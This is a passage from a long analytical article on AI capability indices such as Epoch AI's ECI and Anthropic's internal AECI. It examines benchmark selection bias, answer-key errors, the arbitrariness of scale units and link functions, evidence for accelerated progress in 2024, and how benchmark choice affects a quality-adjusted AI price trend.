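Testers can reduce the bias by averaging several runs at each setting before choosing the best. Averaging 16 runs, the number Epoch AI uses for most models on GPQA Diamond, cuts the random error to a quarter of that of a single run. With five settings, the bias would then be about 0.9 percentage points instead of 3.5. Testers can remove the bias completely by choosing the best setting from one group of runs and publishing the score from a new run at that setting.

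### Do models do better on tests that developers report?

Ho and colleagues looked for signs that developers train for particular benchmarks or publish only flattering results. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had publicly reported a score on it. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, because the unreported ones tend to be newer and harder. This left nine reported benchmarks, which they compared with the ten unreported ones that had scores for the most models.

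They then estimated every model's capability twice, once from each group. To put both estimates on the same scale, they included one benchmark in both groups as an anchor, and they repeated the analysis with different anchors.

Capabilities estimated from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher on average, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress. To test whether chance could explain the difference, Ho and colleagues split the benchmarks at random 100 times for each anchor. The p-value, which is the share of random splits that gave a difference at least as large, ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22. The test therefore gave no clear evidence that developers trained models for the reported benchmarks or reported scores selectively.

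The test could have missed a substantial effect. If the differences from random splits follow a bell curve, the gap would have had to reach roughly 0.2 to 0.25 units, or four to six months of progress, to pass the usual 5% threshold.

The test also can't detect an advantage that all models share. If training for well-known benchmarks raised every model's performance on them equally, the fit would estimate a lower difficulty for those benchmarks. The models' estimated capabilities would then be the same with both groups, so the measured difference would be zero.

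Averaging could also hide an advantage for one developer. If a tenth of the models gained 0.3 units on reported benchmarks and the rest gained nothing, the average difference would be at most 0.03 units. Comparing the two estimates separately for each developer would be a better test.

The researchers also did not compare developers' scores with independent ones. Epoch AI ran some of the tests in the reported group, including FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, so exaggerated results from developers on those tests would not have affected the data. Measuring such exaggeration would require pairs of scores for the same model and benchmark, like the 65% and 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

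### Anthropic's internal version of the ECI

Anthropic introduced its own version of the index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The AECI relies mostly on private benchmarks, and Anthropic uses it to check whether its models are improving faster than before.

The first system card gave the results only as a chart. The statistician behind AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* had to read the values off it. Later cards give numbers, including those from Anthropic in July 2026 and from Anthropic in September:

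| Model | AECI in July | Benchmarks | AECI in September | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 67 | 159.5 | 97 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 162.1 | 40 | 160.7 | 64 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | – | 162.0 | 46 |

Anthropic refits the whole scale whenever it adds models and tests, so the two older models' values fell although the models had not changed. Mythos 5.1's September value is almost equal to Opus 5's July value, but in the September fit Mythos 5.1 is 1.3 points ahead. That lead is small compared with the uncertainty, since Mythos 5.1's 95% interval runs from 158.2 to 169.0.

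Comparing the AECI with the public ECI is even less reliable. In October, Mantell and Stewart gave a public value of 166 for Claude Fable 5.1, the general-release version of Mythos 5.1. The 4-point difference from Anthropic's figure doesn't mean either is wrong. An error in one of the few links between Anthropic's private tests and the public ones could shift all the Claude models' scores relative to competitors'. Both scales set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, but Anthropic names no second anchor in its descriptions of its method, so a point on its scale may also differ in size from a point on Epoch AI's.

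A model's value also depends on which tests are included. Epoch AI found that Claude models do better at software engineering than expected from their general ECI, so a collection with more software tests would tend to give them higher values. Anthropic calls the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty. It also had few tests hard enough for Mythos Preview, which made that model's value less certain.

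Anthropic calculates its intervals by refitting the scale 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. These intervals are probably too narrow, because any two of the random selections share most of their benchmarks. For a simple average, this method gives intervals about half as wide as the standard calculation does.

The AECI is more useful for comparing Claude models within one fit. Mythos Preview was so far above the earlier trend that the rate of improvement appeared to rise by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where Anthropic split the trend. By September, three later models had values consistent with a single jump followed by progress at the old pace. But Anthropic keeps only each model's highest-scoring configuration for this trend, which may introduce the same bias as choosing the best of several scores.

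Outsiders can't recalculate the index without the private results. Anthropic did give METR scores on 212 benchmarks for METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1, and METR ran a few tests of its own. But the assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic, so it was only partly independent.

### Epoch AI's reviews of benchmarks

Independent testing doesn't help if the benchmark is faulty. Stewart (2026) announced in the October 8 issue of *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had begun reviewing benchmarks to provide a consistent source of information on their quality. Epoch AI grades each benchmark as verified, flawed, or lacking enough information to decide.

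Mantell and Stewart reported the next results two weeks later. Epoch AI had graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and had too little information to judge four others. These eight may not be typical, but it is a serious problem if outsiders can't judge the quality of half of them.

Epoch AI has also found errors in its own benchmark, FrontierMath. About 42% of the original problems had errors serious enough to require correction or removal, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, which cites Epoch AI's release. Epoch AI corrected roughly 135 problems and dropped about 12, leaving 338.

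Errors like these distort the scores of the best models most. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, and no model ever gives the wrong answer listed in the key. A model that answers 95% of the questions correctly then scores 85.5%, and one that answers 50% correctly scores 45%. With a slope of 0.1 and a fixed difficulty, the stronger model's estimated capability falls by 11.7 points and the weaker one's by 2.0, so the gap between them shrinks by almost 10 points. Rerunning the test would give the same result, whether the developer or an independent evaluator ran it.

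## What one step on a capability scale means

An ECI point is one twentieth of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A faulty answer key that lowers a strong model's score by 11.7 points therefore shifts it by more than half that distance. A point doesn't correspond to a fixed number of correct answers or a fixed amount of work.

### Why ratios mean nothing

Before Epoch AI sets the two anchor models at 130 and 150, it fits the scale under two other arbitrary rules. The difficulties of all the benchmarks must add up to zero, and their typical slope must be 1. Other choices would fit the scores equally well.

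Ratios of ECI values are therefore meaningless. GPT-5's value is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the ECI, but 46% higher on the original scale of Ho and colleagues, where the two models score 2.65 and 1.81. Gaps between values can still be compared with each other, because a model halfway between the anchors stays halfway whatever numbers Epoch AI assigns to them.

Some uses of a capability scale don't depend on its zero or unit. For the scale behind the AI price index, Zhu set these by fixing GPQA Diamond's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1, and neither choice affects the index.

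New results or a new method can still change the size of an ECI point by widening or narrowing the underlying gap between the two anchor models. They can also move other models relative to one another. In values that Epoch AI published in the summer of 2026, GPT-5.2 scored 153.3 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.1. By late November, after the change of method, their scores were 155 and 153, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, which increased GPT-5.2's lead from 0.2 points to about two.

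### Converting scores into points

Under the ECI formula, one more point multiplies a model's odds of success on a benchmark by a fixed factor, which depends on the benchmark's slope. A model that scores 75% has odds of 3 to 1. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a point raises the odds by 8%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it raises them by 23%.

The two benchmarks have the same difficulty, so the difference comes entirely from their slopes. The next table converts a gain of two percentage points into ECI points:

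| Rise in score | ECI points on WeirdML | ECI points on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 49% to 51% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 79% to 81% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 89% to 91% | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 95% to 97% | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| 97% to 99% | 14.0 | 5.3 |

A gain of two percentage points on ARC-AGI corresponds to 0.4 ECI points in the middle of the curve and 2.5 ECI points between 95% and 97%. A small gain near the ceiling can therefore imply a large gain in capability, but it can also result from luck or a corrected answer key.

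*A benchmark is a sensor* calculates this effect for the hardest FrontierMath problems. A score of 50% implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4. The calculation assumes that scores are equally noisy all along the curve, but according to the post, they vary less near the ends. With the spread that Epoch AI assumes in its Bayesian fit, the error at 95% would be about 1.7 points, still more than twice the error at 50%.

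### How short curves make a long line

A single benchmark covers only a short stretch of the scale. Longer trends come from placing several S-curves end to end, as in these results from an earlier ECI fit by Epoch AI:

| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 98 | 17% | – | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 118 | 74% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
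| o1-preview | 135 | – | 31% | – |
| GPT-5 mini (medium effort) | 142 | – | 78% | 19% |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 150 | – | 87% | 25% |

From Llama 2-7B to GPT-4, the GSM8K score rises by 75 percentage points, which corresponds to 27 ECI points. From GPT-4 to GPT-5 mini, the OTIS Mock AIME score rises by 77 percentage points, but this corresponds to only 16 ECI points because that benchmark has a steeper curve. If its slope were half as large, the same rise would correspond to about 33 ECI points, and progress after GPT-4 would look twice as fast.

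The fit has to estimate the slopes from models that took both an old test and a new one. Those models often score near the top of the old test and near the bottom of the new one, as GPT-4 does here. The estimated slopes then depend on the link function, the assumed curve that converts the gap between capability and difficulty into an expected score.

Suppose two models score 80% and 90% on an old test, and 10% and 20% on a new one. On the ECI's S-curve, if the two tests have equal slopes, rising from 80% to 90% takes the same gain in capability as rising from 10% to 20%. The same two models produced both rises, so the slopes must be equal.

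Statisticians also use a lopsided S-curve, called the complementary log-log:

score = 1 − exp(−exp(α(C − D)))

This curve approaches 0% slowly and 100% quickly. With equal slopes, going from 10% to 20% takes a capability gain 2.1 times as large as going from 80% to 90%. The new test must therefore be 2.1 times as steep as the old one to match the two models' scores. With the mirror image of this curve, the new test must instead be less than half as steep as the old one.

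Now suppose this pattern repeats every year. The best model climbs from 20% to 90% on the current test, and at that point it scores 20% on the next. The three curves turn the same scores into very different histories:

| Assumed curve | Progress in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ECI's S-curve | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Complementary log-log | 1 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Its mirror image | 1 | 2.1 | 4.4 |

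Progress is steady on the first curve, slows sharply on the second and speeds up on the third. Scores from more models could in principle show which curve is right. For a third model with 95% on the old test, the three curves predict 35%, 32% and 32% on the new one, a difference too small to distinguish from ordinary noise. For a model with 99%, they predict 73%, 61% and 59%. These differences are large enough to be useful, but errors in the answer key most affect scores so close to 100%.

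### Why the scores fix the order but not the steps

Critics of capability scales accept that a higher value usually means a better model, but they object to treating equal differences in value as equal differences in capability. They argue that the benchmark scores determine the order of the models, while the size of each step comes from the curve that the scale's builders assumed.

The objection becomes stronger if each benchmark can have its own curve. Suppose three models have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3, and we change these to 1, 4 and 9. We can then redraw each benchmark's curve so that, for example, a benchmark on which a capability of 2 gave 50% now gives 50% at 4. Every expected score stays the same. Any other change that keeps the models in order would fit equally well, so the scores determine only the order. Researchers who allow each benchmark its own curve, as in a method called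 Mokken scaling, therefore don't try to measure the distances between models.

Benchmarks probably don't all share the same curve, because a benchmark's curve depends on how difficult its questions are and how that difficulty is spread. On a test with half its questions from GSM8K and half from OTIS Mock AIME, scores would level off near 50% once models had mastered the GSM8K word problems, then rise again as they learned to solve the competition problems, which doesn't fit a single S-curve. Real benchmarks are usually less extreme, but there is no particular reason to expect them to follow exactly the same curve.

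*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes both sides of this old dispute in educational testing. Some researchers defend fitted scales because a statement about odds, such as "this student's odds of a correct answer are twice that student's", has a clear meaning. Others reply that the scale is merely convenient, since any transformation that keeps the order gives an equally valid model.

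The defence works best for the Rasch model, in which all questions have the same slope, so a step in ability multiplies the odds by the same amount on every question. On the ECI, a point raises the odds by 8% on one benchmark and 23% on another. Even a perfect Rasch scale would measure only success on the chosen questions, so doubling a model's odds on a chemistry exam doesn't make it twice as good a chemist. *Position* (2025) makes the related point that ability in such statistical models is defined by the assumed formula and shouldn't be confused with observed accuracy.

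### What the data can settle

Ho and colleagues tested one alternative to the S-curve, a straight ramp with flat ends:

score = α(C − D), limited to the range from 0 to 1

Raising a score from 80% to 90% takes twice as much capability as raising it from 50% to 60% on the S-curve, but the same amount on the ramp. The two curves fit the data about equally well. The S-curve explained 86.4% of the variation in scores and the ramp explained 86.8%, while the AIC, another standard measure of fit, was slightly better for the S-curve. Both curves are symmetric, so the comparison doesn't test an asymmetric one.

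Scatter in the scores makes it hard to choose between curves that differ by only a few percentage points. In the earlier ECI data, for example, Falcon-7B and Baichuan 2-7B had almost the same ECI, 95 and 94, but scored 7% and 25% on GSM8K.

The ECI would probably still show a broad rise if one common curve were replaced with another. The index correlates at about 0.97 with models' ranks, so a chart of ranks against release dates looks much like a chart of ECI values. But ranks are a poor measure of progress. If a company released ten slightly different versions of a model instead of one, every better model would move nine places further ahead of every weaker one.

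Two series can also follow very different trends and still have a correlation of 0.97. The numbers from 1 to 100 correlate at 0.97 with their squares, although the numbers rise at a constant rate and the squares rise faster and faster.

The ECI's ordering of models holds up fairly well when researchers change both the data and the formula. *Messier* (2026), a collection of results from AI agents on individual tasks, fitted a Rasch model to its data and compared the resulting ability estimates with the ECI. The rank correlation was 0.84 for general capability (across 74 models) and almost the same for programming and mathematics separately. This supports using the ECI to rank models roughly, but a rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the steps between them.

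### A straight line and an exponential curve

A chart of the ECI over the past two years is close to a straight line, while a chart of METR's time horizon in hours curves steeply upwards. Both can describe the same progress, even though the first looks like steady improvement and the second like rapid acceleration.

At the ECI's launch, five points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. If that relationship held exactly and the ECI rose by 15 points a year, the horizon would grow eightfold each year:

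| Year | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 15 minutes |
| 1 | 145 | 2 hours |
| 2 | 160 | 16 hours |
| 3 | 175 | 128 hours |

This happens because METR's curve uses the logarithm of task length where the ECI uses difficulty, so the logarithm of a model's horizon corresponds to capability in the ECI. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also uses the logarithm of the horizon, to put it on a roughly linear scale.

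The ECI could be written in the other form too. If H = e^C and K = e^D, its formula becomes:

score = H^α / (H^α + K^α)

A steady rise in C is exponential growth in H. The C and H versions give the same expected scores, so we can't use benchmark scores to choose between them.

Treating hours as the true measure of capability leads to odd conclusions. One set of METR's estimates gives 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Claude Opus 4.6. Measured in hours, the gain between these two versions was larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On the ECI, it was five points, a quarter of the distance between the anchors.

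The exponential growth may partly reflect how long people take on harder tasks. As difficulty increases, the time a person needs tends to multiply rather than grow by a fixed amount. A less skilled person may also need several times as long as an expert for the same task, but we wouldn't normally conclude that the expert is several times as intelligent. If human time rises exponentially with difficulty, steady improvement in AI will look exponential when measured in hours of human work.

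Hours are still the better unit for some questions. An employer pays for labour by the hour, so an agent that can take on jobs twice as long may save far more money, however much its underlying capability has changed. The exponential chart reasonably shows how the length of software tasks that AI can complete has grown, but it and the straight ECI line are equally weak evidence about whether capability in general is growing exponentially.

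### A unit based on the search for an answer

In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) tries to avoid the problem by defining difficulty without using test-takers' scores. Models must continue sequences such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia", where the hidden rule might be "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". Difficulty depends on how hard it would be to find a rule that produces the right continuation.

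The measure of difficulty is the sum of two parts, both in bits. The first is how improbable the rule's wording is under a small language model, given the sequence. The second is the logarithm of the number of tokens, or pieces of text, a model needs to carry out the rule. If the wording has a probability of 1 in 2³⁰ and the rule takes 1,024 tokens to carry out, the difficulty is 30 + 10 = 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the effort of a systematic search for the answer.

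Measuring difficulty in bits gives the scale a true zero and a unit that doesn't change when new models arrive. Among twelve AI models, the resulting abilities had a correlation of 0.76 with the ECI. However, difficulty still depends on which language model assigns the probabilities. The same growth can also still be plotted as a straight line or an exponential, because ten more bits means about 1,000 times as much search. Hernández-Orallo argues well that bits measure search effort, but that doesn't settle whether each additional bit is an equal step in capability.

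### Epoch AI's reply and familiar pairs of models

Epoch AI's documentation claims less for the index than many charts of it suggest. Epoch AI maintains that equal gains in ECI points are equally "impressive" in theory, and that a change in the slope of the trend means faster or slower progress. But it says that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. In the discussion when the index came out, it added that no ECI value marks human level or artificial general intelligence.

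The claim about slopes is more reliable for sudden changes than for gradual ones. Rescaling can turn a gently curving trend into a straight line, but if the speed of progress suddenly doubles, it also doubles at that moment on any smooth rescaling, including one from C to e^C. A jump in speed could still be an error if the fitted slopes of new benchmarks introduced around the same time are wrong, which matters for the apparent acceleration in 2024.

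The claim about impressiveness is harder to defend. Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities of 1.01 for GPT-3 (the text-davinci-001 version), 1.62 for GPT-4 and 2.61 for GPT-5. The second jump was about 1.6 times as large as the first, yet many people found it less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, such as GPT-4o and o3, made the change feel smaller. They warn that the estimates for early models rest on sparse data.

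The choice of scale is another possible explanation. All three scales below keep the models in the same order:

| Scale | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Second jump divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated capability, C | 0.61 | 0.99 | 1.6 |
| Time horizon converted from C | 3.6 minutes | 152 minutes | 42 |
| 1 − e^(−C) | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.75 |

The second jump can be much larger than the first or somewhat smaller. The third scale is an arbitrary choice, but we can't rule it out based on people's impressions, because it matches them better than the other two do.

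Ho and colleagues recommend describing a difference in capability by comparing it with the gap between two familiar models. For example, they put o1-mini about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" above GPT-4. This is easier to understand than 0.56 capability units, and it doesn't depend on the scale's zero point or unit, though it does depend on how the scale is fitted to the benchmark scores. O1-mini was 53% of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in the original estimates, but 44% in the ECI values from the summer of 2026.

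Claude Fable 5.2 is about as far above GPT-5 on the ECI as GPT-5 was above GPT-4. The later gap is 24 points, and the earlier one was 23.8, using GPT-4's ECI of 126.2 from the summer values. GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, so the earlier gap could easily have been anything from 20 to 29 points.

People's memories of the models are also an imperfect guide. Users may remember a model's speed or price as well as its ability, and Ho and colleagues point out that their scale doesn't include speed or price. Someone who mainly writes emails may have noticed little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5, even if a mathematician noticed a large one.

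Some comparisons between jumps hold on any scale. If o1 is better than GPT-4 and worse than GPT-5, the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is larger than the jump from GPT-4 to o1, because it includes that jump. When neither jump includes the other, comparisons are more reliable if the models are close together on the scale, since even a curved scale is nearly straight over a short stretch. Comparing a rise from 150 to 160 with one from 160 to 170 therefore depends less on the assumed curve than comparing either with a rise from 100 to 110.

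## How far the trend depends on which benchmarks are included

Before anyone built a capability index for language models, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues argued in *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) that the machine learning method that looks best can depend on which benchmark tasks researchers use. They were mainly concerned with rankings. A trend over several years depends even more on the choice of tests, because its early part comes from one set of tests and its late part from another.

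### The measured rate and what moves it

Ho and colleagues estimated that the capability of frontier models rose by 0.55 units a year. GPT-5 and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet are 0.84 units apart on their scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so this is about 13 ECI points a year. The rate changed when they used different data:

| Data | Units a year | ECI points a year, roughly |
|---|---|---|
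| All benchmarks, results from 2023 on | 0.55 | 13 |
| 100 random subsets of the benchmarks (95% range) | 0.43 to 0.64 | 10 to 15 |
| Results from before 2023 added | 0.42 | 10 |

Small differences in the rate lead to large differences in forecasts. Under the formula that Ho and colleagues use to convert capability into a time horizon, growth of 0.43 units a year multiplies the horizon by about 120 over three years, while growth of 0.64 units a year multiplies it by about 1,200.

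The starting year matters as much as the choice of benchmarks. The 95% interval is 0.45 to 0.67 for the main estimate and 0.37 to 0.46 when older results are included, so the two barely overlap. Each interval reflects only how well a straight line fits one set of data, not the uncertainty about which set to use.

### Why removing benchmarks at random is a weak test

Ho and colleagues refitted the scale on random subsets of the benchmarks and measured the trend each time. The median rate was 0.54, almost the same as with every benchmark included. This is good evidence that the trend doesn't depend on one or two unusual tests.

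Agreement among random subsets is much weaker evidence that the full collection gives the right rate, because a random subset usually has the same mix of subjects as the full set. Suppose 30 of 40 benchmarks test mathematics or code and 10 test other skills. A random half will usually contain about 15 mathematics or code benchmarks and 5 others. Only about 1 in 4,600 random halves would contain ten of each, so 100 draws would probably include none. If AI were improving twice as fast in mathematics and code as in everything else, nearly every subset would still show the faster rate.

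Removing whole groups of benchmarks would be a harder test. Ho and colleagues split the benchmarks into those that developers report and those they don't, but they compared the models' capability levels in the two groups, not the rates of progress. Indices built from a single kind of task come closer to this test, and Epoch AI used two of them to study whether progress sped up in 2024.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

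The claim first came from a search for a change in the trend's slope. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, and the best fit put the break in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before the break and 0.69 after it, or 1.95 times as fast, just short of the factor of 2 they used as a threshold. Adding the results from before 2023 gave a factor of about 1.7 and a break in mid-2024.

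A method that can place a breakpoint anywhere will often find one in noisy data even when the underlying trend is straight. To measure how often, Ho and colleagues simulated models and benchmarks with known rates of progress. When the simulated progress was steady, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. With moderate noise, it detected a real doubling of speed within two or three months if all models sped up. Noise affected detection time far more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising the noise from half the usual level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

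Suppose steady progress and a real acceleration are equally likely, and the method never misses a real acceleration. With a 38% false alarm rate, an alarm raises the probability of a real acceleration from 50% to only 72%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study.

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested the claim by fitting eight curves to the early part of the data, including a straight line, an exponential and a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It scored each curve by how well it predicted the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process. A curve that bends only to fit noise should predict poorly.

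Epoch AI examined four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning tasks. Progress had sped up on the first three. Two straight lines described these three best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the study supports an acceleration but doesn't establish the current rate.

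The conclusion also held when Epoch AI used only major named releases from three leading developers. Another version of the analysis filled in values between releases so that more frequent releases couldn't be mistaken for faster progress.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark's unusual conditions may explain this, since models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Developers haven't focused their recent training on such conditions. But the data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

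The three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming. In both fields, a computer can check answers, which makes it easier to train models by rewarding correct ones. Epoch AI warns that skills without such checks may not have improved as much.

### How much depends on GPT-4

Epoch AI updated the ECI comparison with data from 1 September 2026. Reasoning models had advanced by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models.

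The slower rate for non-reasoning models depends heavily on GPT-4, which set the record in March 2023 with an ECI of 126.2. Almost a year later, Claude 3 Opus beat it by only 0.3 points. Refitting the line without GPT-4 raises the non-reasoning rate from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year. Reasoning models then improve 1.3 times as fast as the others instead of 2.2 times.

GPT-4's score is also uncertain. The June version scored 121.9, and if the March version had scored the same, the earlier rate would be 8.3 points a year.

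The one-off jump is more robust. In mid-September 2024, the line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the line for other models, or 4.9 points above it without GPT-4.

GPT-4 should not be left out, because the slow year after its release is part of the history of the frontier. Ho and colleagues still found the acceleration after adding models from before 2023, and Epoch AI's April study, which included GPT-3.5, found it too. But part of the apparent acceleration seems to be a recovery from that slow year, which would help explain why Ho and colleagues found the break in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models.

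### Did the scale change along with the models?

Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as many new benchmarks, often in mathematics, programming and multi-step problems. Critics of the ECI argue that the new tests may have changed what the scale measures. They calculate that benchmarks released from 2024 on have slopes about 1.5 times as high as older ones, so they separate models more sharply.

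Benchmarks with steeper slopes, where scores rise faster as capability increases, don't by themselves make the trend accelerate. If the fitted slopes are right, the same rise in score translates to a smaller gain in capability on a steeper benchmark.

The slopes may be wrong, though. The original least-squares fit penalised extreme values, which tends to reduce steep slopes. When the critics removed the penalty, the newer benchmarks' slopes were about 2 times as steep as the older ones', rather than 1.5 times. If 2 is the right ratio, the penalised fit overstated gains on the newer tests by about a third relative to gains on the older ones. An apparent acceleration of 1.95 times would then be about 1.5 times. This calculation is rough because removing the penalty also changes the capability estimates, and the resulting slopes are not necessarily more accurate. The Bayesian method could make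 a similar error, since it pulls the slopes of benchmarks with few scores towards the typical value.

The mix of skills tested could also make the index accelerate, even if every slope were right. Suppose models improve by 8 points a year in both general knowledge and reasoning until 2024, after which reasoning improves by 16 points a year while knowledge stays at 8. If all the new benchmarks test reasoning, the index will rise by 16 points a year, double the old rate. If half of them test knowledge, it will rise by about 12, or 1.5 times the old rate. Reasoning did speed up in this example, but the size of the measured acceleration in "AI capability" depends on which tests people wrote.

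The critics' explanation fits all four of Epoch AI's measures reasonably well:

| Measure | Did it speed up? | The critics' explanation |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Yes | Newer benchmarks are steeper and focus on reasoning |
| METR's time horizon | Yes | Long tasks separate models more sharply than the very short ones |
| Mathematics index | Yes | The one benchmark from before 2024 has a slope 30% to 40% lower than the others |
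| WeirdML V2 | No | The same kind of task covers the whole period |

METR's time horizon comes from human working time instead of a fit across benchmarks, but it also combines different sets of tasks. About a quarter of the tasks are very short software actions, and most of the rest are much longer jobs. The critics found that the trend in METR's scores bends at about the point where models master the short tasks. An agent must get many small steps right to finish a long job, so a slight improvement at each step can greatly increase its chance of success.

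The best reply is that METR's trend has stayed fast. If the acceleration came only from the move from short tasks to long ones, growth should not have sped up again once models were working mainly on long tasks. The doubling time is roughly 3.6 months in recent figures, compared with seven months from 2019 to early 2025. However, METR added new, longer tasks in November 2026, so the recent rate may partly reflect another change of tests.

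Results on WeirdML can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict a steady trend there. One is that reasoning models are better mainly at the work developers trained them for, and the other is that the acceleration came from joining different tests. There is fairly strong evidence that progress in mathematics and programming sped up, but much weaker evidence that AI improved faster at everything.

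### Tests that could settle the dispute

Epoch AI says the main obstacle is a shortage of benchmarks that cover many generations of models, and it would like more in subjects other than mathematics and programming. A long-running test of, say, translation or legal analysis would be especially useful, because if its scores also began rising faster in 2024, the change would be hard to explain by the mix of subjects or the linking of tests.

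Index builders could also remove all the mathematics benchmarks, then all the programming benchmarks, and publish the trend each time. They could do the same with benchmarks grouped by release date. Benchmarks from before 2024 soon become too easy to measure progress at the frontier, but they may still be hard enough to show whether progress sped up in the first months after the break.

Testers could check the slopes by running more non-reasoning models from 2023 and 2024 on the newer benchmarks. Models that still score well above zero would be the most useful. Many recent models can also run with little or no reasoning, and testing them this way would help show whether a new benchmark favours reasoning.

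In their simulations, Ho and colleagues varied the noise, the size of the speed-up and the numbers of models and benchmarks, but not how sharply newer benchmarks separate models. Repeating the simulations with steady progress and benchmarks that separate models more sharply over time would show how often this change in the benchmarks produces a false finding of acceleration. Ho and colleagues suggest replacing their search for a break in the trend with methods from time-series statistics or sequential testing, which might produce fewer false alarms.

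### The trend after GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2

Epoch AI's September update included a forecast, and two record-setting models have since put it to the test. GPT-6 Astra was out by 4 September, and Claude Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. The table compares their scores, as reported by Bogaart and colleagues, with the forecast for those dates:

| Model | Forecast ECI | 90% prediction interval | Actual ECI |
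|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 165 | 162 to 171 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 168 | 164 to 174 | 174 |

Astra was well inside its forecast interval, while Fable 5.2 was at the upper edge. At 14 points a year, the frontier would have reached 174 in about April 2027, so Fable 5.2 arrived roughly five months early. If the forecast were right, a new record model would score above its interval about one time in 20.

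Bogaart and colleagues note that AI's contributions to AI research could be speeding up progress, but that Fable's score is only one data point. Some of the difference between the score and Epoch AI's forecast may come from the scoring, since Epoch AI made the forecast before it switched to the Bayesian method.

If we add both models to Epoch AI's fit, the rate for reasoning models rises from 14 to about 16 points a year. Comparing only the first and last models gives a less stable figure, because a single strong release can raise it by a quarter. The frontier rose at about 15 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026, but the rate is 19 if the comparison ends with Fable 5.2.

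The new scores are also evidence against the slower long-run rates. Starting from GPT-5's 150 points in August 2025, a rise of 10 points a year would have put the frontier at about 163 in November 2026, and a rise of 13 at 166 or 167, both well below 174. When Ho and colleagues fitted a trend to results up to September 2024, it also slightly underestimated the following year's progress. Including the models from before 2023 made the underestimate larger.

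### The same ranking with a different price trend

Zhu's study of AI prices shows that the choice of benchmarks can change a trend while barely changing the ranking of models. In the study's first version, removing benchmarks flagged for possible contamination changed the yearly price trend by 0.49 log points.

In a revised version, Zhu lowered the main estimate of the yearly fall in quality-adjusted prices from 0.73 log points to 0.51. The first version's data ended in August 2026, the only month for which prices came from live websites instead of archived pages. Only 9 listings appeared in both July, which had 295, and August, which had 242. Yet among the 203 models with a price in both months, the median change was zero. The apparent fall in August came from the change of source, so Zhu ended the main analysis in July.

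To adjust for quality, Zhu first estimates how much more buyers pay for a more capable model. The calculation then works roughly like this:

change in adjusted price = change in average log price − (price of capability × change in average capability)

Suppose the average price stays the same for a year while the average capability of the models on sale rises by one unit. If each extra unit of capability normally adds 1 log point to the price, the adjusted price has fallen by 1 log point, or 63%. If a unit adds only 0.5, the adjusted price has fallen by 0.5 log points, or 39%, even though the models and their listed prices are the same.

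The average listed price rose by 0.07 log points a year between January 2025 and July 2026, so the estimated fall comes entirely from the rising capability of the models on sale. Statistical agencies usually follow the price of the same product over time. That method misses most of the change, giving a fall of only 0.07 log points a year, because existing models rarely changed price while better ones were released at similar prices.

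Zhu flagged six of the ten benchmarks that link old and new models because models released in different years did better or worse on them than their estimated capability implied. Contamination could cause this pattern, but so could other differences between models from different years. The more direct test, which compares models released before and after each benchmark, was impossible for seven of the ten because almost every model in the data was newer than the benchmark.

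The revised study reports the effect of removing the six benchmarks under three ways of handling errors in the capability estimates:

| Treatment of capability estimates | Yearly fall with all ten | Yearly fall without the six | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws from each model's plausible range | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |
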